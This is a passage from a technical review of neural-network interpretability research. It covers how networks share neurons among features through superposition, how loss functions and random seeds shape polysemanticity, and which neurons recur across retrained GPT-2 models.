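- If A is 1 and B is 0, the activation is 2. The neuron adds 1 to A's output, which is correct, and 4 to B's output, which should be 0.
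- If B is −1 and A is 0, the activation is ½. The neuron adds 1 to B's output, which is correct, and only ¼ to A's.

A therefore interferes badly with B, though B hardly affects A. A separate neuron can fix this by firing when A is positive and subtracting a larger amount, such as 5, from B's output. The total is then −1, which the final ReLU turns into zero. The network still gets B wrong when B is active and A is positive, but this rarely happens if both features are sparse.

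### How many gates can share a layer?

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, designed a network by hand that shares its gates much more widely. It computes the AND of every pair of input features. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, so one neuron per AND would require 499,500 neurons. The alternative works as follows:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with a weight of 1 for each.
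2. Give every neuron a bias of −1, so that it fires when at least two of its inputs are active.
3. To read "*a* and *b*", average the activations of all the neurons that connect to both *a* and *b*.

Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, and each connects to any given input with a probability of 10%. About 100 neurons then connect to both members of any pair. If three of the 1,000 inputs are active, the average readings are:

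| Members of the pair that are active | Correct answer | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.1 |
| One | 0 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.03 |

A threshold of 0.5 separates these averages, although individual pairs vary around them. The layer has about one-fiftieth as many neurons as it would with one neuron per AND, and each neuron contributes to nearly 5,000 ANDs. So the shared neuron in the phrase example was inadequate only because it was on its own, and other neurons with different combinations of inputs can resolve the ambiguity.

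The method depends on sparsity. If 20 inputs were active instead of three, even a pair with neither member active would have an average reading of about 1.1.

Hänni and colleagues prove that for any fixed limit on the number of active inputs, a layer can keep every reading within ε of the right answer using a number of neurons that grows only as log⁸*n*/ε², where *n* is the number of inputs. Guaranteeing this for every allowed input takes far more neurons than getting the averages right. Shi and colleagues point out that log⁸*n* is about 25 billion for a million inputs, if the logarithm is to base 2. That is a twentieth of the 500 billion pairs of inputs, before counting the factor of 1/ε² and any constants. The theorem shows that sharing takes fewer neurons than one per pair once *n* is large enough, but we can conclude little from it about layers of realistic size.

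### When the inputs and outputs share neurons too

In the example above, each input had its own channel into the layer. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, keep the inputs, the neurons and the outputs all in superposition. Their network computes a chosen list of ANDs instead of every pair. In the simplest case, where each input belongs to only one AND, the construction has four steps:

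1. Give each input feature a random set of neurons as its code. The layer receives the sum of the codes of the active features.
2. Average over a feature's code to estimate whether it is active. The estimate is exactly 1 or close to 0 if no other feature is active, with a small error if one is.
3. For each AND, choose another random set of neurons, called an output channel, and send both of its inputs to every neuron in the set. With a bias of −1, each of these neurons computes the AND.
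4. Average over the output channel, give the result a new code, and use further ReLUs to round small errors down to zero.

In steps 1 to 3, averaging and sending are both linear, so Adler and Shavit multiply the two matrices together in advance. The network therefore doesn't need a layer with one neuron per feature to hold the estimates. The channels overlap, so each neuron takes part in many gates. The rounding in step 4 also acts on shared neurons, so it doesn't require one per feature either.

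Output channels work badly for an input that many ANDs use, because the input would activate too many channels at once. The network instead uses one reusable code for each such input, much like the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues.

The full construction needs about √*N* log *N* neurons to compute *N* ANDs. It makes no errors, so its layers can be stacked to any depth. It assumes that at most two inputs are active. Allowing *v* active inputs multiplies the size by a factor that grows as *v*2^*v*, so the construction quickly becomes impractically large.

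This is close to the limit on computation mentioned earlier, which Adler and Shavit prove by counting. A million ANDs can appear in at least 1,000,000! different orders, and a network design that can produce any of them needs a different setting of its weights for each. Specifying the weights therefore takes at least 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, a single square weight matrix would have to be at least about 1,500 neurons wide. For *N* ANDs, the minimum width is proportional to √(*N* log *N*).

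This limit is far below one neuron per gate. The counting argument applies to a design that must handle any list, so the limit doesn't contradict the smaller networks of Hänni and colleagues, which perform the single task of computing all pairs in a fixed order.

| Task | Neurons, up to constant factors | Limit on active inputs |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of *n* inputs, one neuron per AND | *n*² | None |
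| All pairs, shared neurons, separate inputs | log⁸*n*/ε² | Any fixed number |
| All pairs, shared neurons, inputs in superposition | √*n*/ε², times powers of log *n* | Any fixed number |
| A deep circuit with *n* gates per layer | *n*^(2/3)*s*², times powers of log *n* | *s* in every layer |
| Any chosen list of *N* ANDs | √*N* log *N* | Two |

The first four rows come from Hänni and colleagues and the last from Adler and Shavit. The deep circuit needs extra layers to correct small errors, which would otherwise build up from one layer to the next. It also fails on a negligible fraction of inputs.

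A network can save dimensions without sharing any gates. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that store their inputs in superposition but give each AND its own threshold unit. With a million features, 100 of them active, the paper's leading-order formula requires a stored vector with about 27,500 dimensions if each unit's threshold is halfway between the sums for one and two active inputs. The best threshold reduces this to about 21,000, still far below the number of features. The gate argument predicts this arrangement, which would produce clean gates that read from a heavily shared residual stream.

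### A network with 100 functions and 50 neurons

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training finds them. Braun and colleagues (2025) seemed to have a trained example, which they called compressed computation. Their network had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs using only 50 ReLU neurons.

The trained network treated all 100 features alike and reached a loss of about 0.06, lower than if it had dedicated each of its 50 neurons to one feature. One neuron can compute ReLU(*x*) for one feature, so dedicated neurons would handle 50 features perfectly and ignore the other 50. An active feature is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, so ignoring it gives an average squared error of 1/6. Averaged over all 100 features, that is a loss of 0.083.

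*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traced the improvement to the way the network stored its inputs. Braun and colleagues gave each input a fixed random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. The network's target was *x* + ReLU(*x*), and a residual connection was supposed to deliver the *x* while the neurons computed the ReLU. But random directions are not exactly perpendicular, so the residual connection delivered each input with small amounts of the other 99 mixed in.

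The neurons therefore had to correct this mixing as well. Bhagat and colleagues show that the task is equivalent to training a plain MLP with the target ReLU(*x*) + *Mx*, where the matrix *M* contains the corrections. They ran several tests to find out which part of the target accounted for the low loss:

- With *M* set to zero, the network no longer beat the obvious solution on sparse inputs.
- A network that had already trained with the mixing lost its advantage as soon as training continued without it. This rules out the possibility that the mixing only helped training find a good solution.
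- Replacing *M* with random numbers also gave a low loss. The loss fell as the mixing became stronger, up to a typical size of about 0.03, and then rose again.
- The directions that the neurons read from and wrote to lay mostly in the 50-dimensional space where the mixing was most strongly positive.

The extra term *Mx* makes the task easier because it is a linear function of the inputs, and 50 neurons can approximate its strongest components without computing 100 separate ReLUs. Bhagat and colleagues built a network from *M* alone that also beat the obvious solution, though not by as much as the trained one, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained. Shi and colleagues add that the experiments were single runs without error bars. Still, the advantage disappears at *M* = 0, which is strong evidence that the low loss didn't come from computing 100 functions with 50 neurons.

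When features were active on at least about 20% of inputs, networks typically gave half of them one neuron each and largely ignored the rest. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, found the same division with sparse features. When they removed the mixing and made each feature active on 2% of inputs, a network trained with squared error learned 50 features perfectly and ignored the other 50.

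That result seems to favor the gate argument, since the features didn't share neurons even though they were sparse. But the absolute-value networks did share neurons under squared error, probably because their final ReLU and biases could remove small false outputs. The compressed-computation network had neither, so any interference stayed in its output.

### Changing the loss

Bhagat and colleagues published the 2025 version of their study as an online post, where a commenter suggested that penalizing large errors more heavily in the loss might make the network share neurons among features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried this by replacing the squared error with the fourth power of the error.

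A small example shows why the loss matters. Suppose a network has one neuron for two features, A and B, which are never active together. If the neuron responds only to A, the network makes no error when A is 1 and an error of 1 when B is 1. If the neuron responds to both, the network's best option is to output ½ for each, which is wrong by ½ on both outputs whichever feature is 1.

| Arrangement | Total squared error over the two cases | Total fourth-power error |
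|---|---|---|
| Neuron serves A only | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron serves both | 1 | 0.25 |

Squared error doesn't favor either arrangement here, but fourth-power error strongly favors sharing because it penalizes one large error more than several small ones.

In the full experiment, the fourth-power loss led the network to learn all 100 features about equally well. Ignoring half of them would have given a loss about 28 times as high. Each feature activated a distinct set of 5 to 7 neurons, but each neuron was activated by 10 to 12 features, so no feature had a neuron to itself.

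To check that these sets identified the features, the researchers moved the activations that one feature produced to another feature's neurons. The network's largest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. They also replaced the network's weights with a simple pattern that used one value for connections inside a feature's set and another for connections outside it, with output weights calculated from these values up to a single scale factor. This raised the loss by only 13%.

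This is close to the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues, but the network computed the 100 functions only approximately. Its outputs were about 81% as large as they should have been. Shrinking them reduces the false outputs that an active feature causes for the other 99, but it introduces an error in the active feature's own output.

The researchers got similar results with every exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, so the effect wasn't specific to the fourth power. The same features, with the same need for a gate, therefore had dedicated neurons or none depending on the loss.

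### What training finds

Other small networks have learned to share gates. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained ReLU networks on the all-pairs AND task, with too few neurons to give each AND its own, and found dense circuits that used each neuron for many pairs. Adler and Shavit report that output channels appeared in toy networks trained by ordinary gradient descent (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025). In *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, a small network had to produce outputs for many more tokens than it had dimensions, and learned to identify each token by a sparse set of shared neurons. The post doesn't fully explain how the trained network works, and cautions that the result may not carry over to larger models.

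Finding a computed feature in a network's activations doesn't prove that training put it there. Hänni and colleagues show that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes every AND readable. For example, if all the weights are +1 or −1 and there are no biases, we can read the AND of *a* and *b* by comparing two groups of neurons: those whose weights for *a* and *b* have the same sign, and those whose weights have opposite signs. With only *a* active, both groups have an average activation of ½, so the difference is zero. With both active, the same-sign group averages 1 and the opposite-sign group 0, so the difference is 1. A researcher could therefore read "prime factors" from a layer that was never trained to detect it, even if no later layer used that feature.

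The evidence that features share gates in large language models is indirect. Networks that compute in superposition over many layers need to correct small errors, so signs of error correction would be consistent with such computation. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments in which small changes to GPT-2's activations barely affected its output, and they call this weak evidence. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites more recent perturbation experiments that found error correction for particular features. But error correction could also benefit a model that only stored features in superposition and computed each one on its own neuron.

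A gate might still get its own neuron if false alarms are unusually harmful, as they could be for neurons that switch attention heads off. Researchers could test this on the absolute-value task by penalizing false outputs more heavily for some features than for others, keeping importance and frequency otherwise equal, and checking whether the more heavily penalized features get neurons shared with fewer other features.

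## How much depends on chance and on the training loss?

The allocation rule of Scherlis and colleagues describes the best way to divide a layer among its features, but training may not find that division. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, so two features can end up on one neuron while other neurons represent nothing. The loss function can also directly favor a neuron that represents several features, even in a network without superposition.

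### Sharing a neuron while others are free

*What Causes Polysemanticity?*, by Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, uses the term "incidental polysemanticity" for neuron sharing that happens by chance. A preliminary report on the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, demonstrates it in a variant of Elhage and colleagues' toy model. The network has *n* features and *m* hidden neurons, with *m* at least as large as *n*, so every feature could have its own neuron. Each training input contains a single feature at strength 1, which the network has to reproduce.

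The main change is an L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the absolute hidden activations to the loss. This makes the neuron axes special even though no activation function acts on the hidden layer. A feature with a weight of 1 on one neuron costs λ, while a feature with a weight of 0.71 on each of two neurons costs 1.41λ. Training then goes as follows:

1. Every feature starts with a random weight on every neuron. By chance, one of these weights is the largest.
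2. The reconstruction error pushes each of the feature's weights up in proportion to its size, while the penalty pushes them all down by the same amount. If *w* is the feature's vector of weights, those larger than λ/(1 − ‖*w*‖²) grow and the rest shrink.
3. As the length of *w* approaches 1, this threshold rises and overtakes larger and larger weights, until only one is left. The weight that started out largest usually wins.
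4. If two features have the same winning neuron, the signs of their weights matter. With opposite signs, the output ReLU removes the false reading that each feature causes for the other, so both stay. With the same sign, each feature raises the other's output, and the error pushes both weights down until at least one of them reaches zero.

Suppose λ is 0.12 and a feature has weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 on three neurons. The squared length is 0.7, so the threshold is 0.12/(1 − 0.7) = 0.4. The first two weights grow and the third shrinks. By the time the weights are 0.67, 0.52 and 0.23, the threshold has risen to 0.53, and the second weight starts to shrink too. The second and third weights eventually reach zero, and the first settles at about 0.93.

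Once two features share a neuron, the training loss doesn't push them apart. The loss is no higher than if they used two neurons, because the false readings are gone and the penalty is the same. The penalty even works against separating them, since a feature that gradually shifted to an empty neuron would be spread over both neurons on the way, raising its penalty to as much as 1.41λ.

### How many collisions to expect

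A feature's winning neuron is equally likely to be any of the *m* neurons, so two given features have the same winning neuron with probability 1/*m*. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of colliding pairs is *n*(*n* − 1)/(2*m*). For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, that is about 5. The chance of no collisions is only 0.6%, and it takes about 7,200 neurons to raise it to 50%.

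Half of the collisions should involve opposite signs, so about *n*²/(4*m*) neurons should end up with two features. The experiments used 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the number of polysemantic neurons followed this formula fairly accurately. The formula gives 64 such neurons in the narrowest network, a quarter of the total, and 4 in the widest.

Avoiding collisions therefore takes roughly *n*² neurons. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a related result for sparse autoencoders. With at least *n*² neurons, each of *n* features very probably starts with a neuron that favors it over all the other features. A million features would require about a trillion neurons, so widening a language model is not a practical way to eliminate this kind of sharing.

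Sharing a neuron does unusually little harm in the toy data, because no two features ever occur together. One reader of *Incidental polysemanticity* predicted in a comment that the effect would shrink a lot, perhaps to nothing, if features sometimes co-occurred. The reply was that most unrelated features in real data rarely co-occur. The experiments can't settle the disagreement because they didn't vary how often features co-occur. The earlier two-feature formulas suggest that rare co-occurrence would do little to push features onto separate neurons.

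The L1 penalty is also uncommon in practice, though *What Causes Polysemanticity?* reports that noise in the neurons can cause incidental polysemanticity too.

Shi and colleagues point out that a neuron's mixed responses don't show why they are mixed. The preliminary report suggests a possible fix that could also serve as a test. Researchers would duplicate a shared neuron, halve the output weights of both copies, add a little noise to their input weights and continue training. If each copy then came to represent a different one of the features, the original sharing was probably an accident.

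### Could clean neurons be accidents too?

Random assignment also leaves some features alone on a neuron. Suppose each feature is assigned to one neuron at random, and a neuron can hold any number of features. (The toy model allows only two, one for each sign.) The average number of features per neuron then determines how many neurons hold only one.

| Average features per neuron | Neurons with exactly one feature | Neurons with several | Chance that a given feature is alone |
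|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.5% | 90% |
| 1 | 37% | 26% | 37% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 96% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 99.95% | 0.005% |

If a layer had about five features per neuron, a few percent of its neurons could end up dedicated to a single feature by chance. So a minority of that size doesn't show that anything about those features led to their getting dedicated neurons. At ten features per neuron, chance would produce almost no dedicated neurons, and any sizeable minority would need another explanation.

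This is only a baseline, since real features are often spread over several neurons. To improve on it, the other explanations have to predict which features get dedicated neurons.

### Equal loss, different neurons

The random starting weights and the training settings both influence which solution training reaches. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) compressed 512 features into 64 numbers with a fixed random projection and trained a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover them. Each feature was active on 1 input in 64, so a typical input contained eight active features.

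They knew every feature, so they could measure how selective each neuron was by activating the features one at a time. They divided the neuron's response to its strongest feature by the sum of its responses to all 512, and counted the neuron as monosemantic if the ratio was above 0.999.

Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of each training step) reached the same loss with very different neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each and 5 had two. The other 4 had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to most of the features, and the researchers could not work out what algorithm these networks used.

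The clean neurons had moderately negative biases, which act as thresholds against interference, while the most polysemantic ones had positive biases. This suggested a way to steer training towards clean neurons:

1. Start every bias near −1. Typical inputs to the neurons are about 0.125 at this point, so no neuron fires and nothing can learn.
2. Apply slow weight decay to the biases alone. They drift towards zero until some neurons begin to fire, and ordinary training takes over.
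3. Switch the decay off for the second half of training, so that it doesn't affect which final solutions have the lowest loss.

Networks trained this way had mostly clean neurons at every learning rate, with similar or slightly lower loss. An L1 penalty on activations could produce about as many clean neurons, but too strong a penalty hurt performance. The bias method probably works because the first neurons to cross the threshold are those already best aligned with some feature, though the experiments don't test this.

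Even these networks kept about 65 highly polysemantic neurons, close to the number of input dimensions. Together they computed a nearly linear function that raised each feature's output slightly, to allow for the chance that a faint signal was real. So some polysemantic neurons can work together for a reason that has little to do with a shortage of neurons.

The cleaner and mixed networks had similar losses, but the cleaner ones did slightly worse with 256 to 512 neurons and better with more than 512. We would expect this if sharing is useful mainly when there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own.

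Jermyn and colleagues also trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, and on this task the cleaner networks had lower loss. Producing them reliably took a high learning rate or slower decay of the biases, in addition to negative starting biases. This was probably because the task took longer to learn, and the biases had drifted out of the useful range by then. Training could therefore end with mixed neurons even when clean ones would have given lower loss.

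These results make it risky to conclude that mixing features was worthwhile just because a neuron mixes them. It is also less safe to conclude that a feature benefited from having its own neuron, since the learning rate may be the reason it has one. But the networks had more neurons than features, and it is unclear how much the arrangement of features can still vary in this way in a language model with far more features to represent.

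### A loss that rewards mixing

The later paper *Towards Monosemanticity* argues that ties like these depend on the loss function. The toy networks minimize squared error, while language models minimize cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token. For the paper, Bricken and colleagues trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, because a feature can't spread over several neurons, but individual neurons still responded to several features.

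In their example, four contexts, A, B, C and D, are equally likely, and each has its own correct next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts A's token with certainty when the neuron is on and has to guess among three tokens when it is off. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82 nats (units of natural logarithm). If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The mixed neuron gives a lower loss, although it never identifies a context with certainty.

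The table adds two comparisons. One scores the same probabilities by squared error, and the other raises context A's share to half of all inputs and divides the rest equally among the other three contexts.

| Neuron fires in | Cross-entropy, equal contexts | Squared error, equal contexts | Cross-entropy, A on half of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 1.39 | 0.75 | 1.24 |
| A | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
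| A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| A, B and C | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

Squared error doesn't favor a mixed neuron here, but cross-entropy does when the contexts are equally common. Cross-entropy is lowest when the neuron's on-off state carries the most information, which happens when the neuron fires as close to half the time as possible. With equally common contexts, that means firing in two of them. A neuron dedicated to A becomes the best choice when A reaches 40% of inputs, and it fires exactly half the time when A makes up half of them.

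Cross-entropy therefore doesn't always favor mixing, and a context that is common enough can still get its own neuron. The same rule applies with more neurons. Suppose there are 100 equally likely contexts and 50 neurons, with exactly one neuron firing each time. The loss is 0.69 if each neuron covers two contexts, but 2.01 if 49 neurons cover one context each and the last covers the other 51. If some contexts were much more common than others, the loss would be lowest when the common ones had their own neurons and the rare ones were grouped.

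Bricken and colleagues conclude that changing the architecture can't make a language model fully monosemantic. Their example is weak support for such a general claim, because a real neuron's activation can take many values and several neurons are usually active at once. If one neuron fires in A and B and another fires in A and C, both firing together identifies A.

Later experiments with sparse language models fit a more moderate version of the claim. Gao and colleagues trained their weight-sparse transformers with cross-entropy, and only some components were exactly monosemantic. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories. In each of its five MLP layers, only the eight most active of 8,192 neurons could pass on a value for each token.

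To score a neuron, they had GPT-4o-mini describe its top examples, then use the description to pick out ten examples that activated the neuron from a mixture with ten that didn't. Accuracy averaged 87% over 100 neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. An ordinary model with the same number of neurons scored 67%, so width alone didn't produce the improvement. An ordinary model that reached the same loss with an eighth as many neurons scored 61%.

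This is good evidence that a language model can have much cleaner neurons than usual, though it needs more width. It isn't evidence that the neurons are exactly monosemantic, because the activating examples came mostly from strong activations. Children's stories also contain fewer kinds of context than ordinary text, so there was less need to group them.

### What should happen with a new seed

A random seed determines a model's starting weights and usually the order of its training data. Retraining with a new seed but otherwise identical settings can help separate these accounts because they lead to different predictions about what should recur.

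| Account | Should stay the same | Should change |
|---|---|---|
| Importance and frequency | Which features have their own neurons | The position of each feature's neuron in the layer |
| Chance in the starting weights | Roughly how many neurons are shared | Which features share |
| Training settings | The approximate share of clean neurons | Possibly which features have them |
| Cross-entropy | Which frequent contexts have their own neurons | How equally common contexts are grouped |

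The second column can mislead on its own. If 100 features were assigned at random to 1,000 neurons, each would have about a 90% chance of being alone on a neuron, so most clean features would be clean again after retraining. Recurrence is stronger evidence against chance when clean neurons are scarce. With five features per neuron, random assignment would leave a given feature alone only 0.7% of the time, so chance would not explain a feature that had its own neuron under most seeds.

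Shared neurons can be just as informative. In the toy model with 1,000 neurons, the chance that two particular features share one is 1 in 2,000. If the same unrelated pair shared a neuron in several independently trained models, the cause would have to be something about the features, such as never occurring in the same text.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) compared five language models trained from scratch and found that some neurons recur across them. But a recurring neuron isn't necessarily clean, so a test of these predictions has to measure both recurrence and cleanness, and it has to vary the seed. Korznikov and colleagues released 35 models with different widths and levels of sparsity, but all have the same seed and data order, so comparing them can't show how much is due to chance.

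## Which neurons recur when a model is retrained from another random seed?

If the data and task determine which features get their own neurons, mostly the same features should get them when the model is retrained from a new seed. If it is down to chance, the set of features should change from run to run.

Retraining a model several times helps show whether the same features get their own neuron each time. Suppose 30% of the features that have their own neuron in the original model also have one in a retrained model. Each of these features might have an independent 30% chance of getting a neuron in every run, or 30% of them might always get one and the rest never again. Both cases would look the same with one retrained model, but with four, the share of features that recur in all of them would be 0.8% (0.3⁴) in the first case and 30% in the second.

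### Matching neurons across five models

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT2-small (36,864 neurons) and five of GPT2-medium (98,304 neurons), each trained from a different seed. They kept the architecture and training data the same to give neurons the best chance of recurring. A neuron's position within its layer is arbitrary, so they matched neurons by their activations:

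1. They ran the models on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text.
2. For each neuron in one model, they calculated the correlation between its activations and those of every neuron in each of the other four models. They kept the highest correlation for each model.
3. They repeated this after multiplying each layer's activations in the other models by a random matrix, which roughly rotates them. This gave a baseline for how well a neuron would match if the neuron axes weren't special.
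4. They subtracted the baseline from the highest correlation and averaged the result over the four models. They called a neuron universal if this average, its excess correlation, was above 0.5.

For example, a neuron might have best matches of 0.85, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.75, and a baseline of 0.25 in each model. Its excess correlation is 0.575, so it counts as universal. A neuron with the same baseline but one match of 0.95 and three of 0.3 would score only 0.21.

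In GPT2-medium, 1,253 neurons (1.3%) passed the threshold. In GPT2-small, 4.2% passed, compared with 1.3% in Pythia-160M, which has the same number of neurons as GPT2-small. The researchers acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the threshold.

A neuron's best match was about equally close from model to model. The gap between its highest and lowest best-match scores averaged 0.05 for all neurons in GPT2-medium and 0.1 for universal ones. This suggests that a neuron with a close match in one model usually has one in the others, which fits the idea that certain features reliably get neurons. The evidence is weaker for universal neurons, since the researchers selected them for having good matches on average.

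### How much recurrence is that?

We can't work out what share of clean neurons recur from the count of 1,253, because nobody knows how many clean neurons the first model has. But we can calculate how likely recurrence would have to be for different totals of clean neurons if we assume that every universal neuron is clean and recurs in all four other models, and that every clean feature has the same independent chance of getting a neuron in each run.

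| Clean neurons in the first model | Chance of recurring in each other model |
|---|---|
| 98,304 (all of them) | 34% |
| 20,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 71% |
| 1,500 | 96% |

A 30% chance would be too low even if every neuron in the model were clean. Clean neurons are probably a small minority, so the real chance is likely much higher, at least for some features. Even 30% is far above the 0.7% expected from random assignment with five features per neuron.

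The calculation depends on each universal neuron responding to only one feature, which the matching procedure doesn't test. Suppose a neuron in one model reaches 8 on French text and 3 on recipes, each of which makes up 1% of tokens, while a neuron in another model reaches 8 on French alone. Their correlation is 0.94, so the recipes hardly affect the match. A second feature lowers the correlation more if the response to it is as strong as the response to the first. If one neuron responds equally to French and recipes and the other equally to French and poetry, their correlation is only 0.49.

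### What universal neurons have in common

Gurnee and colleagues compared universal neurons with other neurons in the same layer. Universal neurons typically had large negative biases and were active less often, which doesn't fit well with the simplest version of the frequency explanation. They also had larger weights, so they are probably useful enough to offset the penalty from weight decay, though weight size isn't a direct measure of importance.

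Universal and non-universal neurons also differed in the distribution of their inputs to the activation function. The researchers measured each distribution's kurtosis, which is high if extreme values are common, and its skew, which is high if the values have a long tail on the positive side. Most non-universal neurons had a skew of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3, like a normal distribution. Universal neurons had much higher values of both. A hypothetical neuron whose input is −2 on 99% of tokens and 4 on the other 1% would have a skew of about 10 and a kurtosis of about 98.

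We would expect this pattern from a neuron that detects one rare feature. A neuron that adds up many unrelated features should have a distribution closer to normal, because sums of many independent quantities are usually close to normal. But a neuron that detects two or three rare features would also have high skew and kurtosis, so these statistics can't show that a neuron detects only one feature.

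To find out what the neurons respond to, the researchers inspected many of them by hand and then wrote several hundred automated tests. Each test measured how much of the variance in a neuron's activation was explained by a label such as "this token contains a digit". Most of the universal neurons they could classify belonged to a few families.

| Family | What activates the neuron | Where it is most common |
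|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or word fragment | First two layers |
| Alphabet | A single letter and, more weakly, tokens that start with it | A type of unigram neuron |
| Previous token | A property of the token before, such as containing a comma | Layers 4–6 |
| Position | How far into the text the token is | First three layers |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals or verb forms | Throughout the model |
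| Semantic | A topic or context, such as places in Canada or medical abstracts | Not reported |

Alphabet neurons covered 18 of the 26 letters. In the later layers, almost all universal neurons directly raised or lowered the scores of particular sets of tokens.

These families support the idea that the data determine which features get neurons, since common words, letters and grammatical forms appear in any large sample of English. But the tests favored features that are easy to label. Gurnee and colleagues had only rough labels for topics and expected they had missed many interpretable neurons.

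Many universal neurons also had near duplicates in the same model, including 105 that responded to the marker at the beginning of a text. There are therefore fewer features with recurring neurons than there are universal neurons. The duplicates may exist because several neurons with independent errors give a more reliable reading together. Or they may respond to the same common feature but to different rare ones, in which case they aren't dedicated to a single feature. Few of the duplicates had nearly identical weights, which fits both explanations.

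### Neurons that switch attention heads off

Some neurons act on attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head assigns a weight to each token it can read, and the weights must add up to 1, so it can't give every token a weight of zero when it has nothing useful to move.

Attention heads often put most of their weight on the marker at the beginning of the text. The marker contributes little to a head's output. For the median head in GPT2-medium, its contribution before weighting is 19.4 times smaller than that of an average token. A neuron can therefore almost switch off a head by raising the marker's weight. If the weight rises from 40% to 90%, the other tokens share 10% instead of 60%, and the head's output shrinks to about a sixth of its previous size.

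Gurnee and colleagues looked for such neurons by calculating how much each neuron's output weights would increase a head's attention to the marker. They tested the best candidates by removing each neuron's contribution from the input to that head alone. Removing the contribution of one neuron in layer 4 made a head in the next layer attend less to the marker and produce a larger output. They give five more examples of neurons that switch heads on or off.

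A false alarm from these neurons could be especially harmful, so they would be good candidates for dedicated gates. But the researchers selected them by their weights, not by whether they recur or respond to a single feature. The experiments show that individual neurons can control a head, but not that each of these neurons responds to only one feature.

### When universal neurons appear, and what removing them does

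*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues) followed the five GPT2-small models through training, using 5 million tokens of text. It compared one model with each of the others separately, so a neuron could count as universal for one pair but not another. The table gives the average share of universal neurons at three points in training.

| Threshold for excess correlation | 25% of training | 50% | 75% |
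|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.6% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Most of the increase happened before the first measurement, so universal neurons appear early, but we can't tell how early. More than 80% of them were still universal at the next checkpoint; in the last two layers, more than 90% were. The threshold affects the share far more than training time does. Lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 gives more than four times as many universal neurons, so there is no sharp boundary between neurons that recur and neurons that don't.

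Nandan and colleagues also set neurons to zero and measured the change in the model's predictions. Zeroing all the universal neurons had a large effect, while zeroing all the others reportedly had very little. The second result is hard to believe, because the others make up about 94% of the neurons, and zeroing them would remove most of what the MLP layers do. It would be more plausible if they zeroed only a sample of the others, about as large as the universal group, but then the experiment would show only that universal neurons matter more than typical ones.

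Removing universal neurons from the first layer did far more damage than removing them from any other layer. Many neurons in the first layer identify particular words, and later layers rely on that information. The overall effect of removing universal neurons may therefore reflect the first layer's role more than the importance of universal neurons in general.

### Larger models

Gurnee and colleagues suspected that larger models have a smaller share of universal neurons, but their evidence was mixed. GPT2-medium had a smaller share than GPT2-small, but so did Pythia-160M, which is no larger than GPT2-small.

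*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues) compared models of similar size from different families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5), with up to about 30 billion parameters, so the models differed in more than their seed. The researchers matched two neurons if each correlated most strongly with the other, and called these Rosetta neurons. They set no minimum correlation, but when they scrambled the order of one model's activations, they found only about 20 to 100 matches, and that number didn't increase steadily with model size.

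The number of matches grew in proportion to the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. If the power is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so the share of neurons that match falls by about 60%. The trend also held for neurons that matched across three families.

These models differ in architecture and training data as well as seed, so a match between them is stronger evidence that the feature comes from something general about text. The lack of a match is weaker evidence of chance, because the different training data might be the cause.

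Matched neurons were also more selective in larger models. In Pythia, their direct effects on the output concentrated on fewer tokens as the models grew, while the effects of unmatched neurons stayed spread out. Larger models had more matched neurons for specialized text such as code and mathematics, even though all the Pythia models trained on the same data.

Researchers used the activation of one matched neuron in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters to pick out JavaScript from a collection of code in several languages. The neuron's F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.98. An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 for random selection. This is better evidence than a list of top examples, but it covers only one neuron of each type, and the test can't show what either neuron responds to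 outside code.

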